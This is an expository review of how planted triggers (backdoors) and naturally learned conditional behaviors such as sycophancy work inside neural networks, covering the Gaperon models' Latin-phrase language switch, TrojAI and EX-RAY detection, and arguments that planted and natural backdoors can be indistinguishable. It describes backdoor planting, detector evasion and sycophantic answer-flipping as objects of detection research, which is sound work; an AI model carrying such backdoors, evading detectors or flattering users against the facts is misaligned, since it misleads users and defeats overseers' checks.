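# Internal mechanisms of planted triggers and naturally acquired conditional behaviors in neural networks

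## Planted triggers, natural conditional behaviors and how mechanisms are compared

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that someone has deliberately trained a neural network to respond to with a behavior it does not otherwise show. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, planted a harmless one for research by mixing a fixed three-word Latin phrase into the training text. After that phrase, the model switches from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that carry out the switch.

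Models also acquire natural conditional behaviors, which appear only in some contexts even though nobody designed the connection between context and behavior. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the facts. A chat model may correctly choose helium in a multiple-choice chemistry question, but switch to hydrogen if the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen. Nobody chose the user's sentence as a trigger; the model learned the link through ordinary training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this behavior through three openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

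Researchers who plant a trigger know which inputs set the behavior off, so they can generate as many positive and negative cases as they like and score a detector on them. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Researchers don't have this knowledge for natural behaviors, which makes planted triggers a convenient place to test detectors meant for both. If planted and natural behaviors run through the same parts of the network, a detector tuned to those parts has a fair chance of working on either. But if planting leaves its own trace in the network, the detector may have learned to recognize that trace instead.

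### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, took apart, has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. Every layer adds something to the vector. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at position i is

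x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), followed by xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

In this model, the attention term in each layer is a sum over 32 attention heads. Each head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logits at the final position determine the next token. This position is especially important for conditional behavior because it is the only one with access to the whole prompt.

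Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, researchers can treat one head's output as a separate contribution and test what happens without it. They can also look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which some property, such as the output language, varies. The usual method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation over inputs without the property from the average over inputs with it to get a candidate direction v. A circuit is a subnetwork, made up of components and the connections between them, that suffices for some behavior.

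### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a frozen model's activations. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation vector, σ converts the result to a probability, and w is in effect another candidate direction. It detects only linearly decodable information, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes from information that is present in a representation but cannot be decoded linearly.

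A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

with most of the strengths fᵢ(x) at zero on any given input. One dictionary item is a feature, with its strength fᵢ(x) on each input and the direction dᵢ it writes. People then inspect the inputs on which a feature is strong and give it a name. An accurate reconstruction and a tidy name are no guarantee that the feature matters to the output, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses.

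Both tools only observe. Activation patching intervenes. Run the model on a clean input that shows the behavior and store the activations, then run it on a corrupted input that does not, and in that second run overwrite one component with its stored value. Lasnier and colleagues take as the effect the change in log probability of the expected next token y:

Δ = log p(y | corrupted input, component patched) − log p(y | corrupted input).

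A large Δ means that the component carries some of what distinguishes the two inputs. The result can depend on how the input is corrupted. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the stream at layer 3, the behavior recovered by 1% if they had corrupted the trigger with random noise and by 47% if they had replaced it with common English words. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

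Patching takes a separate run for each component, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components. Attribution methods use less compute to assign shares of the output to components or features. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of corrupting a connection as (z′ − z)·∇L, where z and z′ are the clean and corrupted activations and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the receiving component. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every connection at once. The estimate fails where the gradient is flat at the clean input but a larger change would affect the loss. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) address this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

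Ablation removes a component or a direction to test whether the behavior depends on it. Ablating a unit direction r̂ replaces the activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), which has no component along r̂. Steering instead adds the direction, giving x + αr̂, where α sets the strength. To ablate a whole attention head, researchers replace its output with zeros, an average or a value from another input. Zeros are the riskiest choice because they can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive and break the model for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

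### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

Suppose patching yields a list of the ten most important heads for a planted trigger and another ten for a natural behavior, and five heads appear on both lists. The Jaccard index is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, which here is 5/15 = 0.33. This overlap is far more than chance would predict. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 10 × 10/1,024 ≈ 0.1 heads on average. They would share none about nine times in ten, and the chance of sharing five or more is around seven in a billion. An overlap of five is therefore strong evidence against the two sets of heads being unrelated.

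Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, though, because some components matter for almost everything a model does. Among the small language tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared, even pairs with little in common had circuits whose components overlapped at about 0.25 (in a far smaller network, so the figure does not carry over directly). Similar counts can also be interpreted in opposite ways. Lasnier and colleagues treat five shared heads in ten as highly significant. Chen and colleagues found four in ten shared between a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?", and concluded that the two kinds of pressure recruit different heads. These readings are compatible because Chen and colleagues used a stricter comparison. When they kept the opinion and changed its wording, or moved from multiple choice to free-form answers, eight heads in ten stayed the same. An overlap figure is most informative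 alongside two others, one for the same behavior in different words and one for a behavior that should be unrelated.

A list of a circuit's components also omits how strongly each one acts and in which direction. Hanna and colleagues therefore test whether one task's circuit can perform another task. They leave the circuit's connections intact, overwrite all others with corrupted values, and compute the faithfulness (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the resulting performance and b and b′ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching a capital to its country have an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task, a difference that a symmetric overlap score cannot capture. By contrast, Kisako, Kuribayashi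 and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found circuits that overlapped little but still supported each other's tasks. They suggest that a few connections account for much of the effect, in which case counting connections understates what the tasks share.

Similarity of directions is a finer test, since one head can write different things on different inputs. The standard measure is the cosine, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, though it can mislead when all the activations already point in similar directions. A high value suggests that later layers receive the same kind of signal in both cases. A low value does not rule out a shared mechanism, since a single behavior may have several directions, and two behaviors with perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues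 (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions, including perpendicular ones, in which each direction controls whether a model refuses a request. They also found that perpendicular directions are not always independent. Later layers are not linear, so ablating one direction may change how strongly the other shows up there.

Probe transfer is the comparison closest to what a detector has to do. A probe is trained on the planted trigger, frozen, and applied to the natural behavior. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies a toy version in which a probe learns to distinguish shapes on red samples and is then tested on blue ones. An abstraction score α largely predicts how well the probe does on the blue samples, and α = 1 means that shape is linearly represented in the strict sense. For a probe to transfer between triggers and natural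 behaviors, the model's representations must differ between "behavior on" and "behavior off" in much the same way in both settings.

Successful transfer shows that a property can be read in the same way in both cases, which may be all a detector needs, but it does not show that the model uses the property. Probes can memorize word identities, which is why *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points to control tasks with randomly assigned labels. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that with few examples and many dimensions, a probe can fit even shuffled labels perfectly. Failed transfer is also weak evidence. In one test in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), just removing the numbering from the text lowered the accuracy of frozen probes from between 20.6% and 28.9% to about 12%. The information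 may well have still been there, in a form the old probe did not fit. Frank ranks the evidence for claims of this kind in four steps: separating the training examples, generalizing to held-out categories, changing behavior by intervention, and examining how the intervention fails.

An intervention that works on both behaviors is the only one of the four tests that bears directly on causes. If ablating a few heads found with the planted trigger also removes the natural behavior, then both depend on those heads. But an intervention can also work by damaging the model more generally. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the language switch by corrupting the final position at any layer, and this also damaged the model's other output. Corrupting that position would stop nearly any behavior, planted or natural. Controls help rule out this explanation. Lasnier and colleagues compare their ablations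 with ablations of randomly chosen heads, and Chen and colleagues check that the model still answers plain questions correctly. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes a subtler limit, which is that running one task with another's circuit favors components that help the behavior and can miss those that inhibit it. A circuit may score well partly because the inhibiting components are absent.

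### Recognition, transmission and output

A conditional behavior involves at least three steps, so asking only whether two mechanisms are the same overall wrongly treats each as a single thing. The network detects the condition (recognition), carries that signal through the middle layers (transmission) and turns it into behavior (output). Papers divide these steps at somewhat different points and use different names for them.

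| Study | Recognition | Transmission | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulumba and colleagues, planted language switch | composition | latent propagation | readout |
| Frank, political censorship | detection | routing | generation |
| Chen and colleagues, sycophancy | opinion registration | no separate name | answer retrieval |

The rows match only roughly. Kulumba and colleagues assign their phases to particular layers, while Frank's routing is an abstraction inferred from interventions that change the response without affecting detection.

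The sycophancy experiments show how two behaviors can share one stage but not another. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of making a model change its answer from (D) to (B). In one, the user states a wrong opinion. In the other, the user states no opinion, and the experimenters swap the labels of two options so that (B) is correct. They kept only questions on which the opinion flipped a correct answer, so the results describe how a flip happens but not how often.

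They then patched the final position, layer by layer, from the original run into each altered run. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching had almost no effect on the label-swapped run before layer 17, but in the run with the opinion it began to restore the original answer around layer 12. Some information about the opinion had therefore arrived before the model retrieved any answer. After layer 16, the effects of individual heads in the two conditions were strongly correlated (0.85), while in earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26. The late heads deliver an answer, whether sycophantic or honest, and a small group of early heads carries the opinion. Ablating the early group removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy, although in the two other models the signal was spread over more heads.

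The middle stage can also differ. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the other name mentioned earlier. In the other, it recalls the color of an object in a list. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy a word from the context into the output. Between them, the name task uses heads that signal which name the copying heads should ignore, while the color task uses heads that signal which object the question is about. The tasks share 25 of 32 heads, a Jaccard index of 0.78, and differ almost entirely in the step that determines what is copied. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to make the color circuit act more like the name circuit raised accuracy on colors from 49.6% to 93.7%.

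A detector's results therefore depend on which part of the network it monitors. If it monitors the stage that recognizes a Latin trigger, it may learn only the Latin phrase and so can't be expected to respond to anything else. A detector at the output stage may respond to both planted and natural behaviors, but if the triggered model writes French using the same mechanism as for ordinary French, the detector will also flag every French sentence produced without the trigger.

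### Degrees of "natural"

The contrast between planted and natural behaviors is less sharp than it has looked so far. At one end are models from a company's normal training process, whose habits researchers discover afterwards. At the other end are models that researchers engineer to have a particular trait so that they can study it. Safety researchers usually call the engineered kind "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. A biologist's model organism is an ordinary species that is convenient to study, like the lab mouse. An engineered model is more like a strain of mice bred to develop tumors, and it raises the same worry that the symptoms may match those of the natural disease while the underlying disease is different.

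Many cases fall between planted and natural. Researchers can omit or alter one stage of an otherwise normal training run, choosing the change but not the resulting behavior. Models from Chinese developers come out of ordinary commercial pipelines, but they are reticent about some political topics partly because the developers wanted them to be. Even Gaperon, whose trigger was clearly planted, learned it during pretraining along with everything else, rather than in a separate round of fine-tuning afterward.

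The purpose of an engineered model also limits what it can show. A forum post, *three types of model organism*, separates worst-case models, built to make a safety technique's job as hard as possible, from constructed ones, built to resemble a real danger closely enough to teach something about it. Its third category, natural model organisms, covers failures that emerge from realistic changes to training, such as broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow task. A worst-case model doesn't need a realistic mechanism as long as it is harder to handle than the real danger, so that a method that succeeds on it should also succeed in practice. It is uncertain whether planted triggers meet this condition for detectors that read activations. A planted trigger may be well hidden from anyone who studies the model's outputs and still leave an unusually clean signal inside the model. A detector's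 success on it would then be weak evidence that the detector works on messier behaviors that nobody planted.

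## Injected and natural backdoors in image classifiers

The problem of telling planted triggers from natural ones first arose in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. To plant a trigger, an attacker typically stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then assigns that class to almost any image with the pattern. A defender who has only the trained network can run a scanner, which uses optimization to search for a small patch that changes the network's output from one given class (the victim class) to another (the target class). Two such scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, report a network as compromised if they find a patch that is small enough.

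Networks trained on unpoisoned data can have such patches too. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) shows one in a public network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Placing a patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner makes the network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. Magnified, the patch resembles a junco's eye and beak. The network had learned to treat these features as strong evidence for a junco, and it does so even when they appear in the corner of a picture of something else. Vision researchers call this a natural backdoor, and a planted one an injected backdoor.

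Natural backdoors are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of them in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model, found through searches modeled on 20 published attacks. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 93.82% of 50,000 test images to be classified as a single class. Triggers built on three networks also worked on networks with other architectures trained on the same data, in most cases on more than 70% of images, so the backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data.

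Most of the patches that trigger these backdoors exist only because someone searched for them, so the backdoors are not quite like sycophancy, which shows up in ordinary conversations.

### How EX-RAY compares features

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the TrojAI competition, in which teams had to identify the poisoned networks in a set of clean and poisoned ones. The networks in round 2 classified synthetic traffic signs. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural backdoors that scanners could hardly distinguish from injected ones. In one clean network, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. The patch that the scanner ABS found resembled the target class's symbol.

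The 40% figure depends on the scanner's limit on patch size. With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged 218 clean networks, or 39%. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged over 400. But a low limit would exclude the larger planted triggers, which were polygons of 85 to 3,200 pixels.

EX-RAY takes a patch that a scanner has found and checks whether it works through the same features that ordinarily separate the two classes. It splits the network at a late layer, so that F(x) = h(g(x)), where g computes that layer's feature maps (grids of activations, one for each learned pattern) and h is the rest of the network. For a victim image xᵥ and a target image xₜ, it looks for the smallest mask M, with one entry between 0 and 1 per feature map, such that exchanging the masked maps exchanges the labels:

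h(g(xᵥ)·(1 − M) + g(xₜ)·M) = target, and h(g(xₜ)·(1 − M) + g(xᵥ)·M) = victim.

In practice, EX-RAY fits one mask, M₁, to many random pairs of images. It then fits a second mask, M₂, in the same way to victim images with and without the patch. If the two masks overlap enough, the patch counts as natural:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Optimization can also produce two different masks that do the same job, so EX-RAY has a second check. The patch also counts as natural if each mask, used in place of the other, flips the labels in both directions more than 80% of the time. If every patch found in a network is natural, EX-RAY declares the network clean.

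This is activation patching in both directions at once, and the second check resembles running one task with another task's circuit. Both directions are needed because a label can flip when the image gains features of the target class or when it loses features of the victim class. In one clean network, masks fitted in only one direction shared a single entry, while masks fitted in both directions overlapped heavily.

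For the polygon triggers of round 2, Liu and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Poisoned networks caught (of 276) | Clean networks wrongly flagged (of 552) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 | 218 | 71.0% |
| ABS with DeepLift, an attribution method | 152 | 11 | 83.7% |
| ABS with a one-way mask (victim to target) | 157 | 19 | 83.3% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 | 19 | 88.3% |

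EX-RAY removed 91% of the false alarms and lost 22% of the correct detections. Across the datasets in that experiment, it removed between 78% and 100% of false alarms and lost up to 30% of correct detections. DeepLift discarded many more planted triggers than EX-RAY did. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because attribution finds neurons that matter for one class, whereas the test needs neurons that distinguish one class from another.

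These numbers are good evidence that most of the planted triggers used different late-layer features from the ones that separate the classes. Among the exceptions was a poisoned network whose trigger was a red polygon and whose victim and target signs differed in having red or white borders. EX-RAY classified this trigger as natural, which is not obviously wrong as a description of the features involved.

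An attacker can also produce the overlap on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a network so that images with the trigger had internal activations like those of the target class. At the strongest attack setting that still left a working classifier, EX-RAY detected the attacked network but also flagged 65% of 20 clean ones. The network's ordinary accuracy fell from 89% at the weakest setting to 82% at this one.

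### Whether the same repairs work on both

Repairing a network can test causally whether injected and natural backdoors depend on the same parts of it. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are barely active on clean images and then briefly retrains the network. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning hardly removes natural backdoors, and two other repairs designed for planted triggers did no better. They attribute this to natural backdoors relying on features the network learned for its ordinary task, which these repairs are meant to preserve.

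They give a similar explanation for why a detector called STRIP fails. STRIP blends each input with clean images and looks for predictions that stay unusually stable, as they tend to when a planted trigger is present. They say the ordinary features of the clean images obscure natural triggers. For natural patches that worked on every class, STRIP kept its miss rate below 20% in only 3 of 20 networks.

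Liu and colleagues compared planted and natural triggers in five poisoned and five clean networks. They retrained each network to ignore the triggers a scanner had found, then measured how large a trigger the scanner needed afterwards. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the poisoned ones.

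Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, argue that injected and natural backdoors share a cause. Stamping a patch on images fixes the values of certain pixels, which moves every image into one flat slice of the space of possible images. If the patch always works, the network must assign the target label to that entire slice. They trace such flat regions to neurons that stay on one linear piece of their activation function. Their training method resets those neurons and discards training images that drive them to unusual values. It cut the average success rate of planted triggers from 93.34% to 1.91%. For natural triggers, the average success rate over four networks fell only from about 71% to 41%.

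The geometry holds for any patch that always works, however the network recognizes it, so it provides little evidence about whether injected and natural backdoors share internal parts. The uneven results are weak evidence that they often don't. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a natural backdoor may have no small set of responsible training images to remove. In the attacks that Wang and colleagues checked, their method identified over 98% of the poisoned training images, which it could then delete.

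### The indistinguishability argument

EX-RAY and these repairs all assume something about how planted triggers differ from ordinary features. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defense must make such an assumption. They consider a defender searching a training set for poisoned examples. The usual approach is to look for outliers using methods from robust statistics. The guarantees of those methods depend on knowing how the clean data are distributed, and almost no formal description of that distribution exists for photographs.

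Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set. The resulting images were rare but plausible, and their labels were still correct. The trained network became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Without further assumptions, there is no basis for a detection method to flag the hats but not other rare features that predict a label.

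The assumption they add is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with some feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. "Output" here means how firmly the network gives the image its training label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that, when some fixed fraction α of the attacker's p poisoned images is included in training, the trigger's strength s(αp) exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by a margin δ > 0. In a successful attack, the trigger has no effect on a network trained without poisoned images but controls the output of one trained on all p, so the gain from adding poisoned images must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger,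 and a defense would have no reason to single out the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this in eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each setting on random subsets of the data. In seven settings, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of 97% or more. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 60.9%. Half of that training set still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 99.34%. The effect of adding a poisoned image has to be large at some number of poisoned images, but a defender doesn't know that number in advance.

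### From data to mechanisms

The argument is about datasets, and it applies only partly to a network's internal mechanisms. It applies fully in the extreme case where the natural and planted datasets are identical. Suppose that one collection of photographs happens to include cats in hats, and that an attacker deliberately assembles an identical collection. Training on either gives the same network, apart from random variation, so no probe or patching experiment could reveal the attacker's intention.

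Planted triggers may still usually work differently from natural features. A purple polygon doesn't turn one real traffic sign into another, so a network may have to learn something separate to respond to it as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues list separation inside the network among the assumptions that defenses make. This assumption holds for a broad range of attacks but fails when the attacker deliberately trains against it, much as EX-RAY's separation did. The internal difference is therefore best treated as a pattern in how people have planted triggers so far, and researchers need to check it again for each new planting method.

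*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can produce a network that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet can be made to misclassify any input by slightly altering that input. The paper contrasts this backdoor, which requires a secret key to exploit, with the weaknesses that arise naturally in training, which anyone can potentially exploit.

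### What TrojAI found about natural vulnerabilities

The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), returns to the false alarms. Its main analysis of them uses the term "natural vulnerabilities", though "natural trojans" is still used in the summary and some headings. The report prefers the first term because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the network. A clean network that has learned a misleading shortcut is no evidence of that. The distinction concerns intent and leaves open whether the mechanisms differ.

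Reese and colleagues counted a clean network as a candidate if at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified it. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of clean networks met this condition, but in round 2 only 2 of 72 did. The earlier 40% is the false-alarm rate of a single scanner on a different set of networks, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the best detectors would have avoided most of that scanner's false alarms. The detectors may also have misclassified some candidates for unrelated reasons. In some rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a network more robust.

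A more direct test used the traffic-sign networks of round 11. The researchers optimized patches of several sizes against both clean and poisoned networks and measured how often each patch changed the label to the intended one. Small patches on the sign itself, which most resembled the planted polygons, sometimes succeeded far more often on poisoned networks. In many of these cases, the optimization had reproduced the planted trigger. Among patches with over 80% success on images from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same label as that trigger. When the researchers excluded patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, success rates looked similar in clean and poisoned networks. Poisoning had apparently added a strong new trigger and left the natural weaknesses largely unchanged.

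None of the remaining small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". They base this on success rates, and their experiment did not compare the features or neurons involved. The gap in strength is also not universal, since the natural patches that Tao and colleagues found in 20 CIFAR-10 networks succeeded 88% of the time on average. The round 11 networks had defenses against adversarial perturbations, which may have weakened their natural patches.

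The program's experiments on language models covered only planted triggers, not natural behaviors. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when a planted phrase was about to make a model produce a fixed response. The clean prompts included the last word of the trigger, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing that word alone. At the best layer for each trigger, the median AUROC was 99.3%. The average was 99.8% when training had placed the response immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later. Labeling may explain part of this drop, since a prompt with the trigger counted as negative if the response did not appear within 50 tokens. A test with sparse autoencoders was inconclusive.

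## A planted language switch and ordinary language processing

The Gaperon models allow a closer comparison because the same network writes French both when it continues a French text, as any bilingual model does, and when an English prompt contains the Latin phrase that the developers planted as a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues compared the attention heads involved in the two cases and concluded that the trigger takes over existing language circuits. Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer and concluded that its signal bypasses the ordinary representation of French through most of the layers. The two conclusions concern different stages of the computation, and there is less evidence for the second.

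### The triggers in Gaperon

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Later papers call the smallest one 1B. The developers pretrained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and mixed in 25,600 samples for each of two triggers, with each sample appearing once. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) breaks the triggers down into sparse autoencoder features and gives the phrases as *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat* for French and *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum* for German.

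A sample begins as ordinary English prose. The Latin phrase interrupts it, sometimes in mid-sentence, and the text goes on in the target language. One sample gets as far as "a pyro-nervous" in English and, after the German trigger, continues with "Hexe", the German for witch. The models therefore learned to change the language while carrying on with the same content. The trigger tokens made up less than 0.0001% of the training text, but the switch is very reliable. On 1,000 English documents from outside the training data, it worked at these rates:

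| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The German trigger works almost as well as the French one, although German makes up less than 1% of the training mixture. The model's lower exposure to German matters when researchers try to break the switch.

### Which heads the trigger shares with ordinary French and German

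Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages that postdate the models' training data and split each one after 20 to 100 words. They used another language model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish, which gave them matched texts for two patching experiments.

In the trigger experiment, the clean input is an English opening followed by the real trigger. The corrupted input has a fake trigger instead, one of ten other Latin phrases that match the real one in the number of tokens in each word. The natural experiment has no trigger, so the clean input is an opening in French or another target language, and the corrupted input is the same opening in English. The score in both experiments is the log probability of the first token of the continuation in the target language.

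The researchers patched one head at a time, replacing its output in the corrupted run with its average output over all the clean inputs. Averaging removes the subject matter of individual passages and leaves what the clean inputs have in common. The clean inputs all lead to French output in both experiments, but they share the Latin phrase in the trigger experiment and a French opening in the natural one. A head that ranks high in both is therefore more likely to relate to the output language than to the recognition of either condition.

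They then compared the ten highest-ranking heads from each experiment, since no more than about ten stood out. These are the Jaccard indices for the 8B model:

| Comparison of top-10 lists | Jaccard index | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| French trigger and ordinary French | 0.33 | 5 |
| German trigger and ordinary German | 0.43 | 6 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 0.33 | 5 |
| Closest pair of ordinary languages | 0.67 | 8 |

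Across the three model sizes, the overlap between the heads for a trigger and those for its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8B model, head 17 of layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 of layer 30 were prominent for both the French trigger and ordinary French. Most of that model's trigger heads are in its upper third.

Chance can't explain this much overlap, but beating chance is a weak standard. The trigger shares about as many heads with ordinary French as the two triggers share with each other, and fewer than the closest pair of ordinary languages share. Lasnier and colleagues did not list the heads for an unrelated task in Gaperon, which would have shown how much overlap to expect between unrelated tasks. The nearest substitute is *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026), a study by a partly different team. It used almost the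 same patching method to separate the heads that set the output language from the heads that carry the meaning of the source sentence. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.13. This figure is only a rough guide, because the model is different and the lists were longer, each holding 5% of the model's heads. It still suggests that an overlap of 0.18 is weak evidence by itself and that 0.43 is stronger evidence.

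Italian and Spanish have no planted triggers, so they help test whether the triggers created these shared heads during pretraining. Continuing an Italian or Spanish text depends on many of the same heads as continuing a French or German one. Gaperon evidently has a common set of heads for choosing the output language, and the triggers act through them. French overlaps least with the other languages, perhaps because the large amount of French in training gave the model some heads specifically for French.

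The heads serve several languages, and the list for the French trigger also overlaps with the list for ordinary German, so a list of heads can't show that the French trigger engages anything specifically French. Lasnier and colleagues therefore took the head with the greatest overlap in each model and compared its average output under the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Cosines between French and German were much closer to zero, so the same-language similarity isn't just common to all of the head's outputs.

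For French in the 8B model, the cosine is 0.37, so only about 14% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The head's outputs in the two cases are related but far from identical. The measurement covers only one head per model, chosen because it overlapped most, so the average shared head may well show less agreement.

### Removing the shared heads

Patching shows that a head can help restore the switch. To test whether the switch depends on the shared heads, Lasnier and colleagues ablated them and measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the text that actually follows. They compared this with the perplexity after ablating the same number of random heads.

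For German, ablating the shared heads raised perplexity in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. The increase over random ablation ranged from about 0.2 to 50. It was much larger in the 1B and 24B models than in the 8B model, and Lasnier and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. This is the best evidence in the paper for a shared mechanism, because ablating the same heads damages both the planted and the ordinary behavior, while a matched random ablation does not.

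For French, the effect appeared only in the 1B model. In the 8B and 24B models, ablating the shared heads made almost no difference to French after the trigger or to ordinary French. This result doesn't separate the two behaviors, since both were nearly unaffected, but it leaves the causal evidence for French missing in the two models where the French trigger works best.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default mode for these models, with enough redundant pathways to make up for the missing heads. The translation experiments by Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues fit this explanation. When they ablated the 1% of Gemma's heads chosen for their effect on the output language, the model could no longer keep to a target language other than English and mixed several languages within one sentence. Translations into English, Gemma's default language, got worse but stayed in English even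 without those heads.

The analogy is incomplete, though. Gaperon continues an English passage in English by default, so if the shared heads don't signal the switch, other components must. Perplexity may also be too blunt a measure here, because it averages over the whole continuation, and the first few French words already show the model which language to continue in. The average could therefore hide a failure at the moment of switching. A more direct test would be to let the ablated model write freely and check the language of its output, as the translation study did.

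### From the Latin phrase to a French word

Kulumba and colleagues worked only on the French trigger in the 8B model, because their preliminary results for German were too noisy to interpret. They scored each run at the final position by the difference LD between the average logit of a set of French tokens and the average logit of a set of English tokens. Its median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They express the effect of a patch as

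recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100%,

so a recovery of 100% means that the patch restored the whole switch.

The recognition stage mainly combines the trigger's nine tokens. When the researchers restored the residual stream at all nine positions, the switch came back from layer 0 on. Restoring only the last position gave low recovery in the earliest layers and a steep rise around layers 4 and 5, so attention heads gather the information at that position between layers 3 and 7. Many heads take part, as none recovered more than about 3% by itself and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. When the tokens were in random order, every head in layers 3 to 6 had an effect close to zero.

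The order of the tokens within the trigger's three words matters much more than the order of the words. The original phrase succeeded 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other word orders succeeded between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time, but a complete reversal lowered the rate to 69.8%. When all nine tokens were scrambled, only 12% of prompts favored French, compared with 98% of prompts containing the original trigger.

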